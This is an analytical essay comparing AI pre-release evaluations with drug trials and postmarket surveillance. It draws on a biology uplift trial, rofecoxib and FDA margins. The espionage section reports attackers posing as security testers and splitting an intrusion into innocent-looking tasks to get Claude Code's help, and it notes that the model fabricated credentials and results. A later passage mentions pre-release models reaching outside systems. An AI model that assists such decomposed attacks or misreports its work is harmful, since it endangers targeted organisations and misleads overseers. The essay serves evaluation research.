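### The comparison that AI evaluators can't yet make

Toxicologists argue about whether a clean animal study has a likelihood ratio of 0.6 or 0.9. AI evaluators can't have that argument, because they have no comparable set of models with both test results and known real-world outcomes. To calculate predictive value, they would have to count the models in each of these four groups:

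| | Model contributed to serious harm | Model didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Test found the capability | Safeguards may have prevented the harm | Hard to tell a false alarm from a safeguard that worked |
| Test didn't find it | Investigators may never trace the harm to the model | Expected for most models if serious harm is rare |

The last group is the easiest to fill and the least informative. Suppose a developer has released 20 models after negative results, and none has contributed to a catastrophe. If only 2% of models would do so, a developer that ran no tests would have a 67% chance of the same record. The 86% from Monticello and colleagues has the same problem in a milder form.

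To estimate the catch rate, evaluators need more than a handful of models that really are dangerous. If a test caught all five dangerous models it was tried on, its true catch rate could still be as low as 55%. Models from one developer also share data and methods, so five of them provide less information than five unrelated drugs.

Evaluators could start with outcomes milder and more common than a catastrophe. They could compare models' scores on hacking benchmarks with how many flaws the same models find in real software whose owners have agreed to the test. For biology, they could compare quiz scores with how much each model helps people in a laboratory. They would need to decide in advance what counts as a match, since the company staff in Olson's study made that judgment when they already knew what had happened to the patients. The results would not measure real harm directly, but they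 would show whether a low score predicts anything outside the benchmark.

AI developers also have one advantage over drug companies. It would be unethical to give people a drug that badly injured animals just to find out whether it harms people too. But a developer that shelves a model after a worrying result can keep a copy and run controlled studies on it later, so research on how well tests predict real-world behavior can include unreleased models.

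## What follows when a trial finds no significant uplift from AI?

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the kind of laboratory comparison that AI evaluators need. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience spent eight weeks on basic biology tasks. About half could use AI models and the internet, and the rest could use only the internet. Slightly fewer people finished the core tasks with AI than without it. A developer could cite this result as evidence that its models are safe, so it matters how much uplift the trial can rule out.

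### How the trial worked

The participants, mostly undergraduates, could attend 39 four-hour sessions. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to the AI group and 76 to the internet group. Everyone first had four hours of training in using AI. They then worked alone on five tasks that together resemble parts of making a virus, with harmless substitutes for anything dangerous. Staff gave them goals and safety training but no instructions.

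The design addressed several common causes of false negatives. The AI group could use leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which ran without safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests). The staff who scored the samples didn't know which group each sample came from. The researchers had also registered in advance that the main outcome would be completing all three core tasks.

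Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) achieved the trial's primary outcome, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it. This gap fell just short of statistical significance overall, but it was significant among people who attended nearly every session. However, the researchers tested four tasks as secondary outcomes, and four independent tests have about a 19% chance of at least one significant result by luck.

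### What "not significant" leaves open

The p-value for the core tasks was 0.76, meaning that if AI made no difference, the AI group would do at least this well relative to the internet group in about 76% of such trials. The result is therefore unsurprising if AI doesn't help, but it might also be unsurprising if AI helps a little, so a confidence interval is more useful.

The difference between the groups is −1.4 percentage points, and its standard error is

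√(0.052 × 0.948/77 + 0.066 × 0.934/76) ≈ 0.038

or 3.8 points. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives a 95% interval from −8.8 to 6.1 points. This method is rough when so few people succeed. Hong and colleagues use a better one, which gives −9.9 to 6.9 points. At the upper end, AI would raise the success rate from 6.6% to 13.5%, slightly more than double.

The trial was also unlikely to detect a doubling of the success rate. With five successes in the internet group, the AI group needed 13 for a significant result, but a doubling would typically have produced only about ten. Under the exact test the researchers used, the chance of detecting an increase from 6.6% to 13.2% was about 29%. Hong and colleagues report 36% power for an odds ratio of 2, which is slightly less than a doubling of the success rate here, and 73% for an odds ratio of 3.

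The researchers expected 18.8% of people to succeed without AI and 40.4% with it, in which case 75 people per group would have given them 90% power. The tasks turned out to be much harder than they expected. To detect a doubling from 6.6% with the same power, they would have needed at least 350 people per group.

The trial is more informative about large effects than about small ones. If AI has no effect, the nine successes should split about evenly between the groups. The more AI helps, the less likely it is that only four of them fall in the AI group. The table compares each possible effect with no effect, starting from a 20% chance that AI has that effect.

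| AI multiplies the success rate by | Chance of four or nine successes falling as they did | Likelihood ratio against no effect | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no effect) | 25% | 1 | |
| 1.4 | 18% | 0.72 | 15% |
| 2 | 10% | 0.39 | 9% |
| 5 | 0.6% | 0.025 | 0.6% |

The trial is therefore strong evidence against a fivefold uplift, weak evidence against a doubling, and almost no evidence for or against a 1.4-fold uplift. The researchers later pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They also estimated an 85.5% chance that AI helps at all.

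Hong and colleagues did this analysis after the main result was inconclusive, so it deserves less weight than the outcome they registered. They also found that the AI group was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because people who never start a task are counted as behind at every later step. Still, the evidence leans towards a small benefit. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary from Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, claims only "some confidence there was not a large effect", which is about right.

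### How FDA set a margin for diabetes drugs

Drug companies often need to show that a difference is small enough not to matter. Before the trial, they choose a margin, which is the largest difference they would accept. In an equivalence test, the whole confidence interval must lie between a lower and an upper margin. A non-inferiority test checks only the harmful side, so a drug passes if the data rule out harm beyond the margin. The heart-rhythm study works this way, with a limit of 10 milliseconds.

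FDA's *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008) applied the idea to heart attacks, strokes and deaths from cardiovascular disease. Worries about rosiglitazone had made this risk a priority. FDA asked companies to compare the risk on a new diabetes drug with the risk in a control group, and to look at the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the ratio:

- At 1.8 or above, the company needed more data before it applied for approval.
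- Between 1.3 and 1.8, FDA could approve the drug, but the company would generally have to run another trial afterwards to get the figure below 1.3.
- Below 1.3, the company generally didn't need another trial.

The FDA added that a drug with an estimated ratio of 1.5 wouldn't be reassuring even if its upper bound was below 1.8. Otherwise, a drug that clearly raises the risk by half could pass if its trial was very large.

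The precision of such a ratio depends mainly on the number of events, such as heart attacks, and only indirectly on the number of people. With two groups of equal size and D events in total, the upper bound is roughly

estimated ratio × e^(1.96 × 2/√D)

A company whose drug has no effect on the heart needs about 122 cardiovascular events for a 90% chance of getting the upper bound of the 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio below 1.8, and about 611 to get it below 1.3. The biology trial had only nine successes across both groups. Even if the groups had done equally well, the upper bound for the ratio of their success rates would have been about 3.7.

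FDA dropped the margins in 2020. By then companies had completed many large cardiovascular trials, none of which had found an increased risk of events caused by blocked arteries, and some had found a reduced risk. FDA's *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020), a draft that replaced the old guidance, asks instead for at least 4,000 patient-years of exposure in phase 3 trials, with 1,500 patients treated for a year and 500 for two years. At least 600 patients should have established cardiovascular disease. FDA's advisers had recommended that companies run further trials only when earlier data raise a concern.

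FDA relaxed a safety requirement for diabetes drugs after a series of precise negative results. That was a reasonable basis for the change, though it carries some risk because a future drug may work differently from the ones that passed. AI developers who want to drop laboratory trials don't have a comparable record, and their next model may differ more from the last than one diabetes drug does from another.

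### Absolute and relative margins

There is no agreed margin for AI uplift in biology. If evaluators tried both the FDA's ratio of 1.8 and a difference of 10 percentage points, the same trial would pass each on some tasks and fail it on others.

| Outcome | Ratio (95% interval) | Below 1.8? | Difference in points (95% interval) | Below 10 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core tasks | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | No | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) | Yes |
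| Growing cells | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) | Yes | 13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) | No |

Even a large ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it means only a few extra successes if few people succeed without AI, while a modest ratio means many if more than half do. A developer that chose the margin after seeing the results could clear its model in either case.

The choice between measuring uplift as a difference or as a ratio also affects how earlier forecasts compare with the trial's results. Experts and professional forecasters had predicted success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it, a difference of 15 points and a ratio of 2.25. The trial rules out a difference that large, but it is compatible with the predicted ratio. The forecasters' clearest mistake was to expect novices to do much better than they did, with or without AI.

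An absolute difference is closer to what matters, because it shows how many more people out of a thousand would succeed. But it applies only to the conditions of the trial, which gave everyone a working laboratory and the materials. If only 1% of the people who could do the core tasks could also do everything else an attack requires, and AI doesn't help with the rest, an extra 6.9 percentage points shrinks to 0.07, while the ratio stays the same. Evaluators could therefore set the margin as a ratio, then convert it to an absolute difference using the best available estimate of real-world success.

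### Should the result lower estimates of risk?

An investigator on one such trial, writing for METR, argues that finding no significant uplift should somewhat change assessments of current risk. The result surprised most experts and forecasters, and several of them lowered their risk estimates. The trial also gave a first measurement of how well novices do without AI, which people had disagreed about. Evaluators can use that baseline to interpret any larger uplift that later trials find.

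Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, and that the estimates moved closer together. A slight change is consistent with the likelihood ratios above, which imply that people should change their minds a lot if they had feared a fivefold uplift but only a little if they had expected a doubling.

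The same investigator warns against relying on the trial alone. It measured how much help inexperienced users got from the models, which may be less than the models could provide. For example, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work. However, people who used AI more didn't do significantly better at growing cells, so more practice might not have helped much. The trial also tested only one threat model, in which a novice tries to learn laboratory work. It provides little evidence about whether AI could help a team of experts design something new.

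Another study from about the same time found a much larger effect on computer-based tasks. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices difficult biology problems and up to 13 hours for the longest ones. With AI, their answers were 4.16 times as accurate as with the internet alone (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models often did better on their own, so the novices weren't getting the most out of them. The study had only 57 participants, and ten of them alternated in a fixed order between using AI and not using it. But the effect is large enough that these weaknesses probably don't explain all of it. AI can evidently help novices answer questions about biology much more than it helped them carry out the work.

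A common explanation is that laboratory work takes tacit knowledge, the practical skill people learn by doing. Both groups did rate YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. But Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models had often given incorrect advice. The analysis, by the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, also found that 2026 models give more accurate advice.

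This makes the 2025 result less reassuring about current models. A better chatbot wouldn't help much if novices failed because they lacked manual skill, but it might if many failed because the chatbot was wrong. Better advice isn't proof of uplift, though, since nobody has shown that novices with a 2026 model would finish the work. Hong and colleagues say that their results may not be suitable as a worst-case estimate.

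### Proposals for measuring uplift

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard design that compares people alone, AI alone, and people with AI. The main measure is the uplift ratio, which is performance with AI divided by performance without it. Researchers would choose the smallest uplift that worries them, for example fivefold, and recruit enough people for a 95% chance of detecting it. If the result isn't significant, they would run an equivalence test before claiming that the model is safe.

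The biology trial meets this standard for a fivefold uplift. It had a better than 95% chance of detecting one, and its upper bound of 2.62 is well below 5. But the forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold uplift. A fivefold margin could therefore clear a model that nearly doubles the risk, which seems far too lenient.

The ratio is also a problem when nobody succeeds without AI, because it becomes infinite if anyone succeeds with it. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite ratio as a sign that the model has given people a new ability and needs the closest scrutiny. In a small trial, one lucky success with AI would trigger this warning, so evaluators should report the counts as well as the ratio.

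A stricter margin would require much larger trials. At the success rates seen in 2025, getting the upper bound below 1.8 would take roughly 1,800 novices. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,000 per participant, so the larger one could cost up to $22 million, though probably less because most of the costs are fixed. Researchers could also give people more time or choose tasks that about half of them can finish. With 153 people, the cell-growing task already produced an upper bound of 1.62. But uplift on an easier task may not carry over to the hard steps that stop real attackers.

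Evaluators can also learn more from each participant by measuring progress instead of counting successes. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a program for fine-tuning AI models run faster. METR randomly assigned each participant one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot didn't measure how much either model helps compared with no AI, and speeding up software is very different from laboratory biology. But evaluators could use the same method to check whether a new model gives more help than one they have already tested with novices.

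All of these studies risk being outdated by the time they finish. Four new frontier models came out while the 2025 trial was running. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest predicting uplift from benchmark scores with a formula fitted to earlier trials, and running new trials only as spot checks or when a prediction is worrying. Researchers would need many trials to fit such a formula, and so far benchmark scores have been a poor guide to what novices can do in a laboratory.

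The investigator writing for METR instead proposes large trials about twice a year, with benchmarks for each model in between. This would work only if developers can still tighten a model's safeguards after a bad result, so a developer that plans to publish a model's weights would need the trial result first.

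## What do harms found only after release teach about earlier negative tests?

Even a large uplift trial would miss some harms that appear only once many people are using a model. Drug regulators have long records of this problem. Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017), in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, followed all 222 new medicines that FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Over a median follow-up of 11.7 years, 71 of them (32%) had at least one safety event. The 123 events were 61 new boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on a US drug label), 59 FDA safety communications and three withdrawals. For half of the affected drugs, the first event came more than 4.2 years after approval.

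The share of drugs with harms found only after release depends heavily on what researchers count. *New Serious Safety Warnings for Targeted Anticancer Agents* counts any new warning or precaution on the label. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* covers cancer drugs that FDA approved early, on less complete evidence.

| Drugs | Later event | Share affected |
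|---|---|---|
| 37 targeted cancer drugs | Any new warning or precaution | 95% |
| 52 cancer drugs with accelerated approval | Any safety action | 69% |
| 222 new medicines | Boxed warning, safety communication or withdrawal | 32% |
| The same 222 medicines | Withdrawal for safety | 1.4% |

FDA may have been right to approve a drug that later gets a new warning. The Hospitalist reports that most of the main trials behind approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less. A trial of that size will usually miss a side effect that affects one patient in 5,000, and FDA accepts this risk when it approves a drug. An approval is a mistake if the evidence available at the time pointed to an unacceptable harm, or if FDA should have asked for more evidence that would have pointed to one. Only three of the 222 drugs left the market over safety, so FDA presumably still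 thought most of the others did more good than harm.

Downing and colleagues also looked for features that predicted safety events. Drugs with accelerated approval had 2.2 times as many events as others, which is roughly what one would expect from approving drugs on less evidence. Drugs that the FDA approved close to its deadline had 1.9 times as many. Hurried reviewers may overlook problems, but drugs with awkward data may also take longer to review, and the study can't separate the two explanations.

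### Rofecoxib

Merck sold the painkiller rofecoxib as Vioxx. Its main advantage over older drugs such as naproxen was that it caused fewer stomach ulcers. According to FDA's *Vioxx (rofecoxib) Questions and Answers* (2004), about 5,000 patients had taken the drug in studies when FDA approved it in May 1999, and the data showed no increase in heart attacks or strokes. *Testing Treatments* adds that company scientists already knew the drug might promote blood clots, but that the studies were generally small and concentrated on its effect on inflammation.

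In June 2000, the FDA received the results of a larger trial called VIGOR. Researchers had given rofecoxib or naproxen to 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis, mainly to compare stomach damage. The rofecoxib group had fewer ulcers but more heart attacks, 17 compared with 4 in the data used in the published article.

VIGOR had no placebo group, so the gap could mean that rofecoxib caused heart attacks or that naproxen prevented them, which was the prevailing explanation. If rofecoxib had no effect, naproxen would have to prevent 76% of heart attacks to produce a ratio of 17 to 4, a remarkable benefit from a common painkiller. But with so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the relative risk ran from 1.4 to 17.4. At the lower end, naproxen would have to prevent only 28%, so the trial alone couldn't show which explanation was right.

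The published article also left out three heart attacks, all in the rofecoxib group, as the journal's editors reported in *Expression of Concern* (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, 2005). At least two of the article's authors had known about them four and a half months before publication. Including them makes the count 20 to 4 and raises the protection that naproxen would need to at least 40%.

Merck replied that the three heart attacks happened after the cut-off date it had set in advance, according to CMAJ, a Canadian medical journal. A fixed cut-off is sensible because it stops researchers from ending the count when the numbers suit them. But they can still report later cases separately, and readers deciding whether to prescribe the drug would have wanted to know about these.

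FDA's advisers discussed VIGOR in February 2001, and the results reached the drug's label in April 2002. Meanwhile, evidence was building up in other trials. In *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib* (2004), Jüni, Nartey and colleagues pooled the trials to see whether strong evidence had existed before the drug was withdrawn. AAFP's *Tips from Other Journals* gives their results by comparison group:

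| Compared with | Relative risk of a heart attack (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Placebo | 1.04 (0.34 to 3.12) |
| Painkillers of the same family other than naproxen | 1.55 (0.55 to 4.36) |
| Naproxen | 2.93 (1.36 to 6.33) |
| All comparisons | 2.24 (1.24 to 4.02) |

The interval for the placebo trials includes a tripling of the risk, so although someone who looked only at those trials could have reported no difference, that result was very weak evidence against the drug being dangerous. Chance could also easily have produced the differences between the rows, which weakens the case that naproxen explained everything.

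A later analysis of all the placebo-controlled trials of rofecoxib, including unpublished ones, suggests that the risk was detectable earlier. HealthDay's *Rofecoxib Cardiovascular Risk Apparent in Late 2000* reports that the pooled data showed a trend towards harm by December 2000 and reached a p-value of 0.05 by June 2001. The analysts had all worked as consultants for people suing Merck. They also recalculated the result as each trial came in, which makes a false alarm more likely. Still, the estimated increase in risk stayed close to 40% in both 2002 and 2004, and a chance early result would not usually stay that steady.

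The APPROVe trial, which ended the dispute, tested whether rofecoxib prevents growths in the bowel from coming back. Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues report the drug's effects on the heart in *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib in a colorectal adenoma chemoprevention trial*. The trial compared rofecoxib with a placebo in 2,586 patients, so a protective effect of naproxen could not explain the difference in cardiovascular events.

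| Group | Heart attacks, strokes and other clotting events | Patient-years | Events per 100 patient-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rofecoxib | 46 | 3,059 | 1.50 |
| Placebo | 26 | 3,327 | 0.78 |

The relative risk was 1.92, with an interval from 1.19 to 3.11. The two groups had similar rates for the first 18 months, so the independent board monitoring the trial hadn't stopped it earlier. Merck withdrew the drug worldwide on 30 September 2004. By then, more than 80 million patients had taken it, according to *Failing the Public Health* (2004).

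APPROVe implies about one extra event for every 140 people who take rofecoxib for a year. Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026), in *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*, mention a possible worldwide total of 1.3 million extra cases. That figure is probably too high because it applies the trial's excess of 16 cases per 1,000 patients to all 80 million users, many of whom must have taken the drug for much less time than the trial's patients.

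### Why the early trials missed the risk

A trial can miss a harm because the harm is rare, takes a long time to appear, mainly affects patients whom the researchers excluded, or was never measured. Rofecoxib shows how these causes combine.

As with rosiglitazone, an increase in heart attacks and strokes was hard to detect because so many happen without the drug. A trial with two equal groups needs about 65 events for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the risk. At the rates in APPROVe, that takes about 5,600 patient-years. APPROVe provided nearly 6,400, but a trial of 1,000 patients over six months provides only 500 and would typically produce about six events.

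Earlier tests also missed the harm partly because it took time to appear, though how long is uncertain. APPROVe found similar rates in both groups for the first 18 months, but this is itself a negative result from a limited number of events. Moslemzadeh and colleagues, using British medical records, found a higher risk after only three to six months of continuous use. In APPROVe, the groups began to differ in heart failure and related conditions after about five months.

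The early trials also included few patients with serious heart disease, although many people who need a painkiller for arthritis are old and have heart trouble. Jüni and colleagues warned that the risk in such patients could be considerably higher. Researchers had designed most of the trials mainly to measure pain or stomach damage rather than heart attacks.

None of this fully explains the four years between VIGOR and the withdrawal. VIGOR was a positive result for harm, and people found a reason to set it aside. The naproxen explanation was possible, but Merck and FDA needed a quick way to test it, such as a large placebo-controlled trial designed to measure heart attacks. AI developers should plan for the same situation. If a model does unexpectedly well on a dangerous task, someone will suggest a harmless explanation, such as a leaked answer key. The developer needs to test that explanation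 before relying on it.

### How regulators look for harms after approval

The oldest method is the spontaneous report, in which a doctor, patient or company tells the authorities about a suspected side effect. It works best for unusual illnesses with few other causes. A doctor will suspect a new drug if a patient's skin peels off after taking it, but probably won't if a 74-year-old patient has a heart attack, which could easily have another cause.

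Most side effects are never reported. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a review that put underreporting as high as 94%. In Canada, only 4% of 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, were reported to the national programme over six years. Yet one Australian hospital reported 72% of its severe skin reactions to drugs. Because reporting rates vary this much, regulators can't correct for missing reports by multiplying the reported cases by a fixed number.

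They may not know how many people took the drug either. Suppose a regulator receives 50 reports of liver failure:

| Share of cases reported | Actual cases | People who took the drug | Rate of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,000 | 100,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 50% | 100 | 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

The same 50 reports fit a drug that should leave the market at once and one that many patients might reasonably choose to take.

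An absence of reports is also a negative result. If a drug has caused ten serious injuries and each has a 6% chance of being reported, there is a 54% chance that the regulator hears of none. With 50 injuries, that chance falls to about 5%. An absence of reports is therefore much stronger evidence against widespread harm than against a few cases.

FDA's Sentinel system reduces the dependence on voluntary reports. Insurers and health systems keep their own records, run FDA's searches on them and send back summary results. Because the records include people who took a drug and were not harmed, analysts can calculate rates of harm.

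Moslemzadeh and colleagues tested how quickly this kind of search could have revealed rofecoxib's cardiovascular risk. For British users who had a first heart attack, stroke or case of heart failure, they compared exposure to the drug in the three months before the event with the same patient's exposure in earlier periods. Comparing patients with themselves removes the effect of lasting differences between people, such as their genes. This method showed a clear increase in risk with data from the first two years of sales. A second method, which compared these patients with similar users who had no such event, required three years of data.

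These results are encouraging, but the researchers knew which drug and which harm to look for. A regulator that tests 1,000 pairs of drugs and illnesses with no real link between them will get about 50 false alarms at the usual 5% significance level. The first clear estimate was also misleadingly large. It implied that the risk was almost four times as high, while the same method applied to the full five years of data gave a risk 1.83 times as high.

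FDA can also require a company to run further studies after approval. *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics* lists the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act as one of the four legal bases for such requirements. These studies can measure a suspected harm directly, but patients keep taking the drug until the results are in.

The last resort is withdrawal. Merck withdrew rofecoxib on its own initiative, before FDA had examined the APPROVe data in depth.

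The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that the FDA is significantly less able to act once a product is on sale. A company has to satisfy the regulator before it can sell a drug, but after approval the regulator has to build a case against a product that patients already use.

### An espionage campaign run with an AI model

AI tests can miss harms for much the same reasons.

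| Why the test misses the harm | Drug trial | AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Rarity | Side effect in 1 in 5,000 patients | Harmful answer to 1 in 100,000 requests |
| Delay | Cancer after years of use | Failure after days of work, or new tools released later |
| Excluded people | Patients with heart disease | Attackers with more skill or money than the testers |
| Unmeasured outcome | Heart attacks in a study of pain | Harm spread over many innocent-looking tasks |

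The last two rows fit a case that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. Anthropic attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against roughly 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

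The attackers pretended to work for security firms that were testing their clients' defences. Their software divided the operation into small tasks that each looked legitimate, so Claude was never given the whole plan. A test of whether a model refuses openly malicious requests wouldn't reveal this weakness.

It is harder to tell whether Anthropic's earlier capability tests missed anything, because the company's report doesn't name the version of Claude involved. Readers therefore can't match the attack to the results Anthropic published when it released that version. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) explains that medical devices in the US carry unique identifiers partly so that investigators can trace a failure to a particular product.

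Anthropic had not treated its models as harmless in cybersecurity. When it announced the case, it said that its evaluations had shown cyber abilities doubling in six months, and that it was struck by how quickly they had developed at scale. The campaign is therefore weak evidence of a false negative in the capability tests and much stronger evidence that the safeguards failed, since the attackers used prompts to get the model to help.

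To find out whether its tests or its safeguards had failed, Anthropic could rerun its original tests with software like the attackers'. If the model scored much higher, the first tests had understated its ability. If it scored about the same, the tests were sound and the safeguards were the problem. Either way, the version of Claude the attackers used could serve as a positive control for later evaluations, because it is known to have helped with real intrusions.

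The report has the usual limits of a company's account of its own product. Anthropic sees only how people use Claude, so its view that other leading models probably show the same pattern is a guess. Anthropic also found that Claude often overstated its results and sometimes made them up, for example by claiming to have passwords that didn't work. This slowed the attackers, who had to check everything. A model that made fewer such mistakes could do more damage with the same hacking skill.

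### Incidents before release

In 2026, AI developers disclosed incidents in which models that were still being tested, or were used only inside the company, reached external computer systems. The harm came before any sale, so these incidents weren't failures of post-market surveillance. The closest drug example is harm to volunteers in an early trial, such as the men who received TGN1412.

Unlike a chemical in a rat study, which can't leave the laboratory by itself, an AI agent with tools and a network connection can affect outsiders during the test, especially if evaluators stop it from refusing requests so that they can measure its best performance. Exposure therefore begins with the first test that gives the model access to real systems, and a developer that starts looking for incidents only at release can miss those that happen during testing.

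Such an incident is also a test result, because it shows that the model could get past that particular barrier, whatever its benchmark scores were. If the developer had earlier concluded that the model couldn't do this, it should look for the flaw in that conclusion before relying on similar ones.

### Who has to report an AI incident

California, New York and the European Union have passed laws requiring the largest developers to report serious incidents, but New York's is not yet in force.

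| Law | Deadline for reporting | In force |
|---|---|---|
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | From January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models with systemic risk | Without undue delay | Since August 2025 |

These deadlines are short compared with the years it took to understand rofecoxib, but they apply only to incidents the law covers. California's definition mainly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophes, along with some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape control. Under that law, a developer whose model helped steal data without injuring anyone would probably not have to report the theft.

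In 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute proposed a broader system in which developers and the companies that build on their models would disclose incidents and near misses, and an ombudsman would collect complaints from the public. Near misses would be particularly useful because they are more common than disasters and do less harm. But a company that looks hard for near misses will report more of them than one that doesn't, and may appear more dangerous. Regulators would need to know how much each company's models are used and how closely it monitors them before comparing companies' numbers.

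### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

A developer that runs an AI model on its own servers can monitor its use more closely than a drug company can monitor patients. Merck couldn't watch patients take their pills. The developer can record every request, count the model's users, and search old conversations as soon as it learns of a new kind of misuse. Anthropic mapped the espionage campaign and banned accounts over about ten days.

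A developer can also withdraw such a model quickly. In April 2025, OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o within days because it flattered users too much. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants regulators to have the power to make developers and model-hosting websites restrict, suspend or retire a model that causes harm.

A developer can't recall a model after publishing its weights. A hosting site can delete its copy, but people who have already downloaded the weights can keep using and sharing them. After rofecoxib was withdrawn, pharmacies returned their stock and patients eventually used up what they had left, but copies of a model don't run out, and the developer can't see what people do with them. Evidence gathered after release can therefore improve the next model's tests, but it can do little about the model that caused the harm.

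People who misuse AI also try to hide it, whereas patients with a side effect usually want a doctor to find the cause. An attacker may split the work across several accounts or several companies' models so that no developer sees enough to become suspicious. The AI Now Institute says AI products often combine parts from many sources, which makes it hard to trace a harm to one of them. A lack of known misuse is therefore weaker evidence of safety when the likely misusers are skilled.

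Drugs and AI models also differ in pace. Three-quarters of the affected drugs in Downing and colleagues' study went at least two and a half years before their first safety event. An AI developer may replace its model several times in that period.

The most serious difference between drugs and AI is that AI developers can't wait for even one catastrophe to learn from. In APPROVe, the rofecoxib group had 46 events, about 22 more than the placebo rate would predict, and researchers needed roughly that many extra events before they could be confident that the drug was the cause. AI developers have to learn from milder events instead, such as small intrusions and blocked attempts. This may work fairly well for hacking, where minor attacks are common and resemble major ones. But someone who is building a biological weapon may cause no minor incident first, so years without one would be little evidence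 that a model can't help with such a weapon.

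## Who bears the burden when tests cannot rule out a danger?

When tests before release can't settle whether a product is dangerous, and evidence after release may come too late, lawmakers can decide in advance what happens by assigning the burden of proof. After an inconclusive test, the product stays off the market if the company has to show that it is safe, but can be sold if the government has to show that it is dangerous.

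Which rule is better depends on what each mistake costs. Let H be the harm from releasing a dangerous product, D the loss from holding back a harmless one, and p the probability that the product is dangerous. Holding it back is better when

p × H > (1 − p) × D

In the first worked example, the chance of danger after a negative result was 2.6% with the better test and 11.6% with the weaker one. If H is 20 times D, the break-even point is about 4.8%, so only a negative result from the better test justifies release. If H is 1,000 times D, which is plausible for a biological weapon, the break-even point is 0.1%, and neither test's negative result justifies release.

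### The defaults for drugs and chemicals

An American company can't sell a new drug until the FDA approves it. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, call this approval regulation, in which a regulator requires a firm to run tests and uses the results to decide whether the firm may go ahead. The company pays for the tests. It also hopes to sell more drugs in the future, so it has a strong reason to behave well in front of the regulator.

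Thalidomide shows the value of requiring companies to show that their drugs are safe. In 1960 an American company applied to sell the drug. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, didn't know it was causing malformations in Europe, but she held up the application because the company's evidence of safety was poor. She kept asking for more evidence until European doctors discovered the malformations. If she had needed to prove that thalidomide was dangerous, she would have had to let it through. At the time, a drug could go on sale if the FDA failed to object within a fixed period. In 1962 Congress ended this arrangement and also required companies to prove that their drugs work.

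A company that tests its own product has a stake in the results, so regulators limit what it can do. The FDA wrote its rules on good laboratory practice in the 1970s, after inspectors found serious faults in Searle's animal studies and faked data at Industrial Bio-Test, a contract laboratory. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, developers must follow a testing protocol agreed with the FDA, which can inspect their data, processes and systems at will. US law also requires companies to register most drug trials publicly, which makes unfavorable trials harder to hide.

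Companies are less diligent once they have approval. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, the companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to run further studies.

US law started from the opposite default for industrial chemicals. A 1976 law let about 62,000 chemicals already in use stay on sale without new tests. EPA generally needed some evidence of risk or heavy exposure before it could demand tests, and evidence of risk is hard to get without tests. Since 2016, EPA has had to judge the risk of each new chemical before a company can make it, but older chemicals generally stay on sale while the agency reviews them.

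A drug company cannot sell a drug without safety data, while the maker of an old chemical can keep selling it without them. Because a test might show that the chemical is harmful, its maker has a reason not to test it.

### What caution costs

Waiting for evidence can also kill people. Suppose a new drug would prevent 5,000 deaths a year, and the FDA asks for another trial that takes a year. If the drug turns out to be safe and effective, 5,000 people will have died because of the delay. Officials may be too cautious because patients injured by a bad drug are easier to identify than those who died waiting for a good one. In the early 1970s, critics complained of a "drug lag" because some medicines reached British patients years before they reached American patients.

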